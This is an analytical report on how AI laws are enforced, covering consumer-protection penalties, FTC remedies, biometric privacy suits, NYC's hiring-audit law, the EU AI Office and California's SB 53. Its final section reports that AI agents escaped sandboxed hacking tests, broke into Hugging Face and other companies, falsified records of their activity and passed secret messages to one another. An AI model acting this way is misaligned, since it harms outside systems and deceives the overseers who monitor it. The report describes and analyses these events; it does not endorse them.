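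Counting this way can also produce implausibly large totals. In the multistate case, Meta said in a court filing that the penalties could reach $1.4 trillion, which legal experts called unlikely if not impossible (Ortutay and Chan, 2026, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*). The states settled for $17 billion, about 1.2% of that. Meta will pay over ten years, so the average yearly payment is less than 1% of its 2025 revenue of $201 billion.

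The Institute for Legal Reform (2020), an arm of the US Chamber of Commerce, complains that states can turn a single act into a multimillion-dollar penalty by multiplying the maximum, even if nobody was misled. The criticism is fair, since a company can't easily work out in advance how much it could owe. But that uncertainty also pushes companies to negotiate, and the Meta cases suggest that juries and negotiators arrive at far less than the theoretical total.

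California's attorney general can enforce both SB 53 and the state's consumer law. The $1 million maximum under SB 53 equals the consumer-law maximum for 400 violations at $2,500 each. A chatbot company that misleads people about its safety could easily pass 400 violations in a day if a judge counts each user. But the consumer law allows larger penalties only when enough users were misled, and a developer that sends the state an incident report late may not have misled anybody.

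In its June 2026 suit against OpenAI, Florida asked for up to $10,000 per violation, PPC Land reports. If a jury found 10,000 violations, the maximum would be $100 million. Texas also announced a suit against OpenAI and Sam Altman under consumer protection law on October 26, according to Kite (2026, *Texas sues OpenAI over ChatGPT safety claims and alleged harm to minors*).

### Section 5 after AMG Capital

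The FTC has much weaker penalties than the states, and it brings AI cases anyway.

For years the FTC recovered money for consumers by going straight to federal court under Section 13(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it ask for a permanent injunction. This was its main way of getting money from first-time offenders, according to the Congressional Research Service's *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021). In one such case a judge ordered Scott Tucker, whose companies had made misleading payday loans, to give up $1.27 billion.

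In April 2021 the Supreme Court unanimously reversed that award in *AMG Capital Management, LLC v. Federal Trade Commission* (Justia, 2021). The Court reasoned that an injunction concerns what a company does next, not the money it has already made. Congress had also created a separate route to refunds, with conditions, in Section 19 of the Act. The justices thought it very unlikely that Congress would have done this if the FTC could already get the same money unconditionally under Section 13(b). The FTC had argued that the other routes gave consumers too little, and the Court told it to take that complaint to Congress.

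Under Section 5 alone, the FTC now has to issue a final order in its own administrative case before it can sue for refunds. It must then show that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. A company that exaggerates what its first AI product can do may therefore keep the money it earned from the exaggeration, unless it agrees to hand it over.

The FTC can partly avoid this problem by relying on a formal rule as well as on Section 5, because even a first breach of a rule can lead to refunds and penalties. Three of the five cases in Operation AI Comply also alleged breaches of the FTC's Business Opportunity Rule, which requires people who sell money-making schemes to back up their claims about earnings. Companies also agree to pay in settlements, as DoNotPay did when it paid $193,000 over its "AI Lawyer" service.

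The FTC has brought 13 cases over AI-washing since 2024, even though an agency that chose cases only for their penalties would have lost interest in plain Section 5 cases after 2021. Because the FTC has no AI statute, this shows only that an agency will use a weak power when it has nothing stronger.

The ruling did not affect state law. Every state lets its enforcement agency seek refunds, and the National Consumer Law Center found that all except Rhode Island also allow penalties for a first violation. That may be one reason the states moved against OpenAI before the FTC did, and the White House's pressure on the FTC to go easy on AI is probably another.

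### What a typical state case brings in

Billion-dollar settlements are rare. Troutman Pepper Locke's database lists 259 investigations and actions against particular targets, and 196 of them (76%) list no payment. The other 63 produced $5.52 billion, but 12 settlements of at least $40 million account for 96% of that. The median of the remaining 51 is $530,000, which might not cover the cost of a long investigation.

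These figures understate how often state enforcement leads to a payment. The database records when an action began and what the company paid, but not whether the case has ended, so pending lawsuits count as cases without payment. The entries for 2026 also have mistakes. The report describes settlements of $12.75 million with a car company in California and $12.2 million with a gaming platform in Alabama, but its list of actions shows no payment for either. If half of the 196 unpaid cases were still open, 39% of all finished cases would have ended with a payment.

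Even with this correction, money can't be the usual reason for bringing a case. None of the four AI matters against companies from early 2026 shows a payment. About one action in 20 produces nearly all the money. The database probably includes Texas's settlements with Meta and Google, and if so, those two make up half the total. An office that wants a large penalty needs a rich defendant, many violations and a judge who will count them separately.

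An enforcer that wins a penalty still has to collect it. Kentucky is seeking penalties and profits from Character.AI, according to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots*, but Character.AI has since gone bankrupt. Clearview has not paid its European fines.

### The biometric laws of Texas and Illinois

Two state laws on biometric data are a good test of whether a neglected statute gets used once its penalty is proven. Both require a company to tell people and get their consent before it records biometric data such as the geometry of their faces.

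#### Texas

The Texas law allows a penalty of up to $25,000 per violation, one of the highest in American privacy law, and only the attorney general can sue. The current section took effect in April 2009, according to the Texas Legislature's *Business and Commerce Code*, although JURIST's *Meta agrees to $1.4B settlement with Texas* (2024) traces the law back to 2001. Despite the size of the penalty, the state did not use the law until February 2022, nearly 13 years after the current section took effect.

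The 2022 suit concerned Tag Suggestions, a Facebook feature that Meta introduced in 2011 and switched on for everybody. It used face recognition on uploaded photographs to suggest whom to tag. The Texas Attorney General said Meta had captured the face geometry of millions of people without their informed consent. According to ZwillGen, the state alleged billions of violations. Ruskusky (2022) reported in *Texas attorney general initiates biometric privacy enforcement action against Facebook* that the state wanted hundreds of billions of dollars. Meta settled in July 2024 for $1.4 billion, payable over five years. The maximum penalty is $25,000 per violation, so the settlement equals the maximum for 56,000 violations.

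#### Illinois

Illinois passed its Biometric Information Privacy Act in 2008 and let individuals sue. A person can claim $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one without proving any financial loss. Although these terms favor plaintiffs, the first prominent suits came only around 2015, including one over Facebook's Tag Suggestions feature.

That suit ended in a $650 million settlement, which a judge approved in 2021 (ABC News, *Meta agrees to $1.4B settlement with Texas in privacy lawsuit*). Texas sued the same company over the same feature about a year later. At the time, lawyers Wieber, Randall and Murin (2022) warned in *Texas AG* that the large Illinois settlements could lead attorneys general to use "seemingly dormant" biometric laws in other states.

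#### Did the money wake the Texas law?

The timing suggests that the prospect of money influenced Texas's decision to sue Facebook, but the payout that mattered was the one in Illinois. Texas law had allowed high penalties all along, and the state acted only after others had made Facebook pay. Suing was still risky because no court had interpreted the Texas law. Keller Postman (2024), the firm that led the case for the state, said it had to deal with "important questions of first impression." An office that can hope for a billion dollars may reasonably sue even if its chance of winning is low.

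Another explanation concerns how the lawyers are paid. Ken Paxton, the Texas attorney general, began hiring private firms for a share of the winnings in late 2020. An investigation by ProPublica and The Texas Tribune found that his office had approved 13 such contracts since 2015, while New York's and California's had approved none. Keller Postman billed $97 million for the Meta case. Paxton says his office needs outside help against companies with "practically unlimited resources." Chris Toth, who used to run the National Association of Attorneys General, doubts this because the office has more than 700 lawyers.

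A firm that gets paid only if it wins has a financial reason to look for statutes with large penalties and defendants who can afford them. In both states, the biometric law went unused until lawyers with a stake in the result began using it. So the idea that enforcers choose laws with proven penalties may describe these lawyers better than the offices that hire them.

The Google settlement is less useful as evidence because Google did not say how much it was paying for each of the two cases it covered. Texas filed both cases in 2022 and settled them for a combined $1.375 billion. One concerned biometric data, and the other concerned the tracking of people's locations and of their browsing in Incognito mode. Bracewell (2025) describes the second as a case under the state's general deceptive practices law. An appeals court had dismissed the location claims before the parties settled, according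 to Mealey's *Texas Settles Google Privacy Suits For More Than $1.3 Billion* (2025). The state's outside lawyers billed $77.3 million of their $156.5 million for the biometric case, according to Bloomberg Law's *Norton Rose Fulbright Bills Texas $156 Million in Google Win* (2026), but that doesn't show how strong the claim was.

Texas also filed both suits before either company had settled, so the settlements did not prompt them. Nor do the two large settlements seem to have led the state to use the biometric law routinely. In 2024 it set up a privacy enforcement unit whose work includes that law, Faegre Drinker reports, but no later suit under it appears to be on record. When Texas sued the camera maker Lorex in February 2026, it relied on the deceptive practices law, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Texas Attorney General lawsuit against Lorex over alleged deceptive trade practices*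 (2026).

Legislators in both states later reduced companies' liability. In 2023 the Illinois Supreme Court held that a company breaks the law each time it scans a finger or face without consent. The defendant, White Castle, estimated that this could cost it $17 billion. In 2024 the legislature limited each person to a single recovery of damages. Since January 2026 the Texas law has exempted most training of AI models, unless somebody uses the system to identify particular people. A proven penalty can therefore lead to lobbying as well as lawsuits, and Texas enforcers now have a narrower law for AI than they had when they sued Meta.

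The biometric laws did affect companies that nobody had sued. In 2018 the photo app Ever began to let users choose whether to turn on face recognition, but only in Illinois, Texas, Washington and the EU. All four had laws on biometric data, though Texas had not yet brought a case under its law. Ever turned the feature on for everybody else.

### Orders to change conduct

A large payment doesn't always come with changes to the product. Google said its Texas settlement required no new disclosures or product changes, according to The Texas Tribune's *Ken Paxton says Google will pay Texas $1.4 billion* (2025). In 2022 a coalition of 40 states settled similar location claims for a smaller sum, $392 million, but that agreement limited how Google could share people's locations with advertisers and required it to report each year on its compliance. Doug Peterson, then Nebraska's attorney general,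 said the money was secondary and the aim was "to stop the bad behavior."

Darren McCarty, who ran civil litigation in Paxton's office until he reported Paxton to the FBI, thinks private lawyers concentrate on the money because their fees depend on it. The Texas settlements with Meta, however, include more than money. Under the 2024 settlement, Meta must warn the attorney general about planned activities that may fall under the biometric law, and the two sides then have 60 days to resolve any objection (The Texas Tribune, 2024). In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay Texas more than $1 billion in a separate case about teenagers and accepted a two-hour daily limit and stricter age checks (Klibanoff, 2026).

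For an AI company, an order may matter much more than a fine. OpenAI could have paid Italy's €15 million fine without changing ChatGPT, whereas Italy's 2023 order took the service offline there.

### Orders to delete data and models

If a company trains a face recognition model on photographs it had no right to use, it still benefits from them after an enforcer makes it delete only the photographs, because the model has already learned from them. Since 2019 the FTC has therefore sometimes ordered companies to delete the models as well. Lawyers call this algorithmic disgorgement.

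| Company | Year | Conduct the FTC alleged | What the company had to delete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge Analytica | 2019 | Collected Facebook data by deception to profile voters | The data and any algorithms derived from them |
| Everalbum, maker of the Ever app | 2021 | Misled users about face recognition and kept photos it had promised to delete | The photos, face data and models trained on them |
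| WW, formerly Weight Watchers | 2022 | Collected children's data through a diet app without parents' consent | The data and algorithms built from them |
| Ring | 2023 | Let staff watch customers' private videos and used the videos for training | Videos its staff had unlawfully reviewed, and models built from them |
| Rite Aid | 2023 | Used face recognition carelessly in its stores | The pictures and algorithms built from them |

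All five orders rest on older law. The WW case relied on the federal children's privacy statute and the others on Section 5. The orders also show that when the FTC can't take a company's profits, it may still be able to take away the product that would earn them. Everalbum paid nothing, and the FTC could collect $1.5 million from WW only because Congress allows penalties for breaches of the children's privacy rules.

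No company has gone to court to fight an order to delete a model. Cambridge Analytica had gone bankrupt and didn't respond to the complaint, and the other four agreed to settle. A company that fought could cite AMG Capital and argue that destroying a model strips it of past gains, which an injunction under Section 13(b) cannot do. The FTC would answer that every further use of the model continues the original wrong, so the order concerns future conduct. The FTC's answer seems stronger for a model built almost entirely from unlawfully taken data. An order to delete a named model would also survive the LabMD objection more easily than an order to be "reasonable," because a judge can tell whether the company has obeyed it.

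Deletion orders are much harder to apply to large language models. The five companies had fairly small, single-purpose systems, and unlawful data made up much or all of the training material. A chatbot developer may train on text from billions of web pages. If 10,000 of those pages held children's data, deleting the whole model would destroy a very expensive product over a tiny fraction of its training data, and a judge would probably find that disproportionate. A narrower remedy isn't readily available, because the only reliable way to remove what a model learned from particular documents is to retrain it without them.

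Cases are also slow. Everalbum stopped turning on face recognition by default in April 2019, and the FTC's order became final two years later. A chatbot company may replace its main model several times in two years, so an order that named only the original would cover a model the company had already retired. The FTC addresses this by covering any work derived from the data, but it may be difficult to trace whether a newer model was derived from it. If the developer has published the model for anyone to download, the order can't reach the copies.

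Deletion is also permanent. An authority can lift a temporary order, such as the one that reopened WhatsApp to rival chatbots, if the company later wins, but a developer whose model has been deleted must pay to train it again. Judges should therefore want firm proof before ordering deletion, and enforcers will probably gain more from threatening it than from carrying it out. A developer that could lose its main model has a much stronger reason to check its training data than one that could lose €15 million.

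Enforcers who worry about what a model can do, rather than where its data came from, need another kind of order. Florida is seeking one under consumer and injury law by asking to bar new models. In Europe, Stan reports, the Commission can now restrict a general-purpose model's access to the market under the AI Act, and it can fine a developer merely for refusing to provide information. No older law gives the Commission such direct power over a dangerous model. California's SB 53 provides for civil penalties but not for taking a model off the market. To do that, the state's attorney general would have to seek an injunction under California's older unfair competition law.

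## Staff, complaints and technical knowledge

A law with high penalties is of little use to an office with nobody to bring cases under it. Consumer protection staff usually have complaint forms, old court papers and familiar expert witnesses to work from. Staff enforcing a new AI law have to assemble these before their first case, often without extra money. New York City's law on hiring algorithms is the best example of the effects, because state auditors examined its first two years of enforcement.

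### What an office can reuse

Lawyers who have brought one deception case can adapt its complaint for the next. Identical passages in the eight states' complaints against OpenAI suggest that offices borrow from each other too. Enforcers also take their methods with them when they change jobs. Samuel Levine, who ran the FTC's consumer protection bureau under President Biden, took over New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) in early 2026. According to *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a client warning from the law firm WilmerHale, he brought the FTC's approach with him.

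The way offices sort complaints also favors older laws. A complaint form usually asks whether the problem concerns a refund, a wage or a landlord, and staff pass the complaint to whoever handles that subject. Someone with a new kind of problem has to pick the nearest category, so their complaint goes to lawyers who already have a law in mind.

A new statute takes preparation to enforce. Since January 1, 2026, employers in Illinois have had to tell workers when they use AI in decisions about them. The legislature left the timing and content of the notice to the state's human rights department, which had postponed its rules as of mid-June, according to Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026). An employer accused that summer of giving a poor notice could fairly reply that nobody had explained what the notice should include.

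As an invented example, suppose a case takes 1,000 staff hours under either law, but the new law first needs 4,000 hours of guidance, forms and training. If the office brings 20 cases, the preparation adds 200 hours to each. If it brings only two, each case takes 3,000 hours, three times as many as under the older law. An office that expects few cases may therefore never start preparing to use the new law.

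An old law may still need new rules before an agency can use it. New York City's general consumer law bans "unconscionable" (grossly unfair) practices, but according to WilmerHale, DCWP can't challenge one until it completes a lengthy rulemaking. A bill introduced in November 2026 would let it move faster.

### What Local Law 144 requires

The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) requires employers to have the bias audit repeated every year, publish a summary of it and notify candidates. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and races. If the tool passes 40% of men and 30% of women, the "impact ratio" for women is 0.75. American enforcers of discrimination law use 0.8 as a rule of thumb, and a lower ratio can prompt them to investigate. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, although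 it may face a discrimination claim.

The penalty is up to $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 for one violation that lasts a year. The law doesn't specify whether a violation means one tool, one job posting or one applicant.

The city enacted the law in late 2021 and made the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) responsible for it. DCWP held two rounds of rulemaking and postponed the start twice before enforcement began on July 5, 2023 (NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*). Vilda Vera Mayuga, then the commissioner, told the City Council in June 2025 that her agency was "not a subject matter expert in artificial intelligence or discrimination issues" (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). She added that the administration that passed the law had provided no new resources to fill the gap.

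The city already had a Commission on Human Rights that handles discrimination at work, but it might not have done much better. It took an average of 593 days to close a case in 2024 (Khafagy, 2026, *Mamdani’s Executive Budget Increases Funding for Worker Protection Agency*).

DCWP's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or lets it override human judgment. Two employers can therefore use identical software while only one has to commission an audit. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules also leave open whether the auditor should examine the tool alone or the whole hiring decision, and what evidence to collect. These gaps make it hard for DCWP's staff to say that a published audit is inadequate.

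### The search of 391 employers

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students at Cornell University acted as job seekers and checked 391 employers in October and November 2023, a few months after enforcement began. They spent up to 30 minutes on each employer and found published audits from 18 and notices to candidates from 13. Of the 267 employers with open jobs in the city, 14 had published an audit and 12 a notice. Most of the sample came from lists of employers that hire Cornell graduates, so results for warehouses or restaurants might differ.

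This doesn't show that 95% of employers broke the law. Some may not have used such a tool, and others may have sent notices by email. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' follow-up questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. The researchers call the result "null compliance" because an outsider can't tell a law-abiding employer from one that ignores the law.

An enforcer should be able to tell, because it can demand documents. According to *Null Compliance*, the law gives DCWP no power to investigate on its own initiative. State auditors later concluded that DCWP can act without a complaint. They are probably right, since DCWP had by then reviewed dozens of companies without one, and WilmerHale notes that the commissioner can issue subpoenas.

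The published audits were suspiciously good, with only nine of their 386 impact ratios below 0.8. The tools may have been fair, but in a companion study several professional auditors said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Publishing a bad ratio could help a rejected applicant sue for discrimination, and a lawsuit might cost the employer far more than a fine, which DCWP was unlikely to impose.

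Published audits remained rare. Gerchick and colleagues (2025) searched for every audit public as of early November 2024 and found 44 reports covering 116 audits. They found audits for about 2% of the Fortune 500, or roughly ten companies.

### The state comptroller's audit

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published a review of DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. The agency received two complaints about hiring tools during that period, according to Hoodline (2026).

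The auditors tested the complaint system by calling 311, the city's public hotline. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that 75% of the auditors' calls about hiring tools never reached DCWP. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that many went to other agencies and that the hotline sent one caller back to the employer that had supposedly broken the law.

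DCWP had also checked 32 companies that had published audits, and found one problem. The state's auditors reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential problems, including weak methods, auditors who may not have been independent, and summaries that employers had not posted properly. These are suspected violations that have not been proven, and one company may account for several. Neither review covered employers that had published nothing, who probably account for most of the violations.

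The agency had arranged for technical help from the city's Office of Technology and Innovation, but it didn't consult that office when deciding whether a company had broken the law. It also didn't use its own "Enforcement Workbook."

In its reply, DCWP accepted 10 of the auditors' 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, better tracking, more use of the technology office, and interviews and demonstrations of the tools. It said it saw no evidence of widespread violations and cited limited resources as the reason it mostly waited for complaints.

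DCWP declined to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a way to find violations without complaints, or to fully investigate the problems the auditors had identified, though it said it might look at some of them. Its claim that violations are not widespread is hard to accept, because it found one problem where others found 17 and doesn't plan to look for more.

### Too few people, the wrong skills or no complaints

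In the record, the lack of complaints is the best-supported explanation for the lack of cases. Misrouted calls explain only part of it. If real complaints were misrouted as often as the test calls, three quarters of the time, the two that arrived would imply about eight in two years, still very few for a city with millions of workers. A rejected applicant usually doesn't know that software made the decision. The required notice would reveal it, but an employer that ignores the law doesn't send one. An agency that waits for complaints will therefore rarely hear about the worst offenders, however many people it employs.

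A lack of the right skills also mattered. The review of 32 companies is the best evidence, because complaints played no part in it. But knowledge of AI may not have been the main thing missing. Checking whether an employer has posted a summary on its website doesn't require an engineer, and the state's auditors were probably not AI specialists. They seem to have had a more careful method, while DCWP did not use its workbook or the experts available to it.

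The agency's own explanation, that it had too few people, has the weakest support, although the agency was certainly stretched. Khafagy writes that in 2024 it handled thousands of complaints with a staff of 40. That figure probably covers only part of the agency, which had a budget of $75 million for the 2026 fiscal year. A staff shortage could explain why the agency didn't inspect hundreds of employers, but it doesn't explain well why staff missed problems in 32 audits they had already read.

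Another test is what DCWP does with more money. Mayor Zohran Mamdani's office has promised 180 more positions over three years, and the agency has a new data research division. According to Law360's *NYC Data Chief On $131M DoorDash Wage Deal, New Division*, the division helped recover $131.5 million from DoorDash for food delivery workers and will use its analytics on more wage cases. The city called the sum a record in September (NYC Mayor's Office, 2026, *Mayor Mamdani Wins Record $131.5 Million From DoorDash for Delivery Workers*). There appears to be no public record of a fine under Local Law 144.

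This seems to be partly deliberate. In an April speech, *Remarks as Prepared*, Levine (2026) rejected the idea that such problems are "too new, too complex, or too technological for existing law." In October, The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reported that his AI strategy emphasized enforcing existing laws. More staff may therefore not lead to more enforcement of Local Law 144, although less than a year under a new commissioner is a short time to judge by. WilmerHale does list algorithmic decisions among Levine's early priorities and advises companies to inventory their hiring tools.

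### The AI Office and older agencies

European governments also had to choose an enforcer, as New York City did in 2021, and some were slow to name one. Novelli, Hacker and colleagues (2024), in *A Robust Governance for the AI Act*, compare three options. A new agency can hire people for the job, but it takes a long time to set up and may not know the industries it oversees. An existing agency knows its own sector but may neglect others. For Germany, they prefer a team of AI specialists, including lawyers and computer scientists, inside an experienced regulator. DCWP had neither specialists nor experience in the sector, so it had the drawbacks of a new agency and few of the benefits of an existing one.

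The figures below are for different years and very different jobs, so they give only a rough idea of scale.

| Office | People | Yearly budget | Work |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Office's model evaluation unit, July 2026 | 36 | No separate figure | The most capable AI models |
| US Federal Trade Commission, early 2025 | About 1,300 | About $425 million | Consumer protection and competition |
| France's CNIL, 2023 | Just under 300 | Under €30 million | All data protection |
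| New York City's DCWP | 40 in 2024, probably not the whole agency | $75 million for fiscal 2026 | City consumer and worker protection |

The FTC's staff total includes people who review mergers and pursue phone scams, and its chairman planned in 2025 to cut it to about 1,100. The CNIL announced an AI department of five people in January 2023. The AI Office's team of 36 is large by comparison, especially since only a few companies build the most capable models. If the team concentrated on ten developers, it would have three or four people for each.

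The number comes from The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday*. *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) instead reports that the office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. The two counts may overlap. In May, five members of the European Parliament warned the Commission that the office's resources did not seem to match its tasks.

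The Next Web reports that the AI Office and its outside evaluators also struggled to get access to some leading models, including Anthropic's Mythos. Until August 2 the office could not compel developers to cooperate, so more engineers would not have solved the problem. The Commission has opened one online channel for whistleblowers at AI companies and another for users. New York City also takes complaints about hiring tools online, but the state's auditors found the instructions unclear.

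### The missing cases in India

India has no general AI statute, but its Consumer Protection Act of 2019 covers defective products and poor services in broad terms. Kumar, Sridhar and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Consumer Rights in India*, think the act could apply to a chatbot that encourages self-harm or gives false information about refunds. They know of no AI consumer case in the Indian courts. They suggest that weak institutional and technical capacity in law enforcement agencies and low consumer awareness "may be the reason."

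They offer no data for this, and their paper contains two other plausible explanations. The act doesn't cover free services, which may exclude many people who use chatbots. Indian courts also often hear AI-era disputes over personality rights, a person's control over the use of their name, face or voice, but in those disputes the victim knows what happened and has a strong reason to sue. As in New York, the people affected may not be coming forward.

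### Technical staff and older laws

A shortage of technical staff weakens cases under older laws as well. Kumar and colleagues point out that under Indian consumer law a person has to show that a defect caused the harm. Tracing a user's behavior to a chatbot's answers is much harder than tracing a burn to a faulty kettle. American states would have a similar problem if they had to prove that one feature of ChatGPT made a teenager dependent on it. Someone would have to test the model, perhaps a version that OpenAI had already retired, and defend the test under cross-examination.

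Technical skill can also make an old rule more effective. Levine argues that minimum wages and bans on deception "do not require perfect knowledge of every algorithmic input." That is true of the legal standard, since an app either paid a delivery worker the minimum or did not. But an office still needs people who can analyze the pay records of thousands of workers, and DCWP used its data division in the DoorDash case.

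Offices without technical staff can still bring cases that depend mostly on documents. The lawyers suing OpenAI can compare the company's answers on the app store questionnaire with its users' chats without needing an engineer to explain how the model works. A claim about the chatbot's design needs expert evidence, which may be too expensive for a small office unless it can share the cost with other states.

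## The 2026 escapes of AI agents under old and new laws

Developers test an AI agent's hacking ability by giving it hacking problems in a closed environment. In the summer of 2026, some agents escaped these tests and got into other organizations' computer systems. California's SB 53, the EU's AI Act and the states' consumer protection statutes had all been enacted by then, so we can compare how several laws apply to roughly the same facts.

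### The incidents

On July 16 Hugging Face announced an intruder had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI said the intruder was a group of its own agents, running on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model. The agents had been taking an internal test of hacking skill and apparently went to Hugging Face to find the answers. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack by itself, days before OpenAI connected it to the test.

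Anthropic said on July 30 that some of its Claude models had entered the systems of three companies during cybersecurity tests, and Meta disclosed a similar breakout. In September, Reuters tied OpenAI to a May incident in which agents took over a German website. OpenAI had not disclosed the incident.

In late August, the research groups METR and Redwood Research published an outside review of the Hugging Face attack, which found that about 700 agents had taken part. OpenAI limited the review to the 18 days from June 26 to July 13, although it had noticed irregular behavior in May. The groups also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how the company had responded, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Enforcers therefore could not rely on the review to show what OpenAI knew and when.

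### What SB 53 makes reportable

SB 53 gives developers 15 days to tell the Governor's Office of Emergency Services about a "critical safety incident," and the report goes to the state, not to the public. The statute lists four kinds of incident:

1. Somebody gets at a model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, without permission, and a person dies or suffers an injury as a result.
2. A catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm.
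3. The developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or suffers an injury as a result.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A test designed to bring out that behavior doesn't count.

A catastrophe here means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident.

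At a legislative hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the emergency office, said the OpenAI hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. He was clearly right about the first three kinds, because the agents injured nobody and no one has suggested damage anywhere near $1 billion.

The fourth kind is less clear. The statute excludes tests designed to make a model deceive its developer. KQED reads this as covering OpenAI's evaluation, but OpenAI designed that evaluation to measure hacking. METR found that agents had falsified some records of their own activity and left each other secret messages, and the state could have argued that this was deception outside any test designed to provoke it. The state would also have had to show a materially higher risk of catastrophe, and a judge might doubt that an attack on a service that hosts AI models shows one.

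Snow spoke before METR published its findings, so he may not have had the best evidence for a report. The office did not change its view afterwards. A spokesperson told Mission Local that the law was not meant to cover every hack that involves an AI company. But the office only receives the reports, and a court could read the statute differently if the attorney general brought a case.

The gap was at least partly deliberate. An analysis by the California State Assembly lists late amendments that limited some kinds of incident to those that cause harm and cut the top penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Before the governor signed the bill, the San Francisco Public Press reported that legislators had weakened the duty to report hacking. An earlier version might well have covered an agent that escaped and hurt nobody.

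According to *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Ziosi, 2026), SB 53 aims to generate evidence about AI risks to improve later policies. By that standard, the law did poorly in its first year, because the most prominent incident produced no mandatory report. California's data breach law, by contrast, can require a hacked company to disclose the theft of customers' data, so Hugging Face may have faced a stricter duty to disclose than the company whose agents attacked it.

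### The complaint about OpenAI's risk tiers

SB 53 also requires the largest developers to follow the safety frameworks they must publish. In the framework it published in May, OpenAI promised to assess every new model for four dangers: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. For each danger it would assign the model a tier from one to three, each with its own safeguards.

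The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, alleges that OpenAI has broken the law at least three times by not doing this. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, found no tiers in the documents for the preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full model in July or GPT-6 Astra in September. OpenAI had assessed the models under its Preparedness Framework, a different policy that doesn't cover loss of control. The company says it is "confident" that it complies and that the two documents describe the same practices.

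This complaint fits SB 53 far better than the hack does. The state would not have to show that anyone was hurt. Nor would it have to show that any customer read the framework or relied on it, as it might in a deception case. OpenAI set the rule itself, so it can't easily call the rule vague. Its best answer may be that it promised only to assign the tiers internally, and did so. But SB 53 also requires the largest developers, when they release a model, to publish summaries of the risk assessments they made under their framework.

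A win would bring in little money. If a judge counted each of the three releases as one violation, the maximum would be $3 million. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty under SB 53, so a nonprofit can only complain. Attorney General Rob Bonta appears to have brought no case under the law, over the tiers or anything else. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, chair of the Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said it was unclear whether any company was complying with it.

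### The EU's talks and requests

According to Foo, in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, European Commission officials said on July 31 that OpenAI and Anthropic had each briefed them on the escapes before going public. The officials expected more information and left open whether to follow up formally.

The officials did not say whether the companies had been obliged to act or had done so voluntarily. The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents. The voluntary code of practice that both companies signed gives them five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, and it lists breaches separately from injuries. The EU's rules therefore fit an event like this better than SB 53 does, although the AI Office could not yet penalize companies for failing to report.

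That changed on August 2. On August 24 the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to developers of general-purpose AI models. Developers of models with systemic risk, the Act's term for dangers on a very large scale, also got questions about their extra duties, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents developers, contrasts the requests with the "very cooperative" supervision of the previous year. A partner at the law firm Sidley Austin told The Next Web that the AI Office can fine a company for misleading answers as well as for refusing to reply.

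These requests may have had little to do with the escapes. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said they covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, and some developers received none because the Commission was already in close dialogue with them (Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026)). She did not name the recipients. OpenAI and Anthropic had been talking to the Commission since July, so it may have skipped them. The copyright questions also suggest a general check on the industry.

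By mid-October the EU was investigating both companies over the hacks, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), and it was unclear whether the AI Act covers a model that escapes from testing.

#### Does the AI Act cover a model under test?

The Act does not apply to research, testing or development of an AI model before a company puts it on the market. A developer can argue that legislators meant this exemption to cover agents in closed tests, and that it still applies when a test fails.

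The Commission has at least three possible replies. First, the exclusion doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, and the agents did reach real companies. This is probably the weakest reply, because that phrase refers to a company's planned trials outside the laboratory, and nobody planned this one.

Second, at least one of the models involved had been released. OpenAI put out a preview of GPT-5.6 in June and the full model in July, so GPT-5.6 Sol may already have been on the European market when the agents attacked Hugging Face. A developer must keep assessing and reducing systemic risks after it releases a model, and it would be odd if it could ignore what the same model did in its own laboratory. Much would depend on facts such as which version ran in the test and whether Europeans could use it that day.

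The last reply, on the unreleased model, is that once a company sells a model in the EU, its duties to assess risks and keep records can plausibly cover the model's development. A serious escape belongs in those records. This would eventually give the AI Office some authority over most models, but only after release. A developer that kept its most capable model for its own use could argue that the market rules never applied, although some lawyers think that using a model inside the company, beyond testing it, is enough to bring it under the Act.

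Timing also makes a fine harder to justify. The attack on Hugging Face took place a few weeks before the AI Office's powers began, so OpenAI could argue that the Commission may not punish conduct from before then. The Commission would have a stronger case against a breach that continued into August, such as poor risk management or failure to report an incident.

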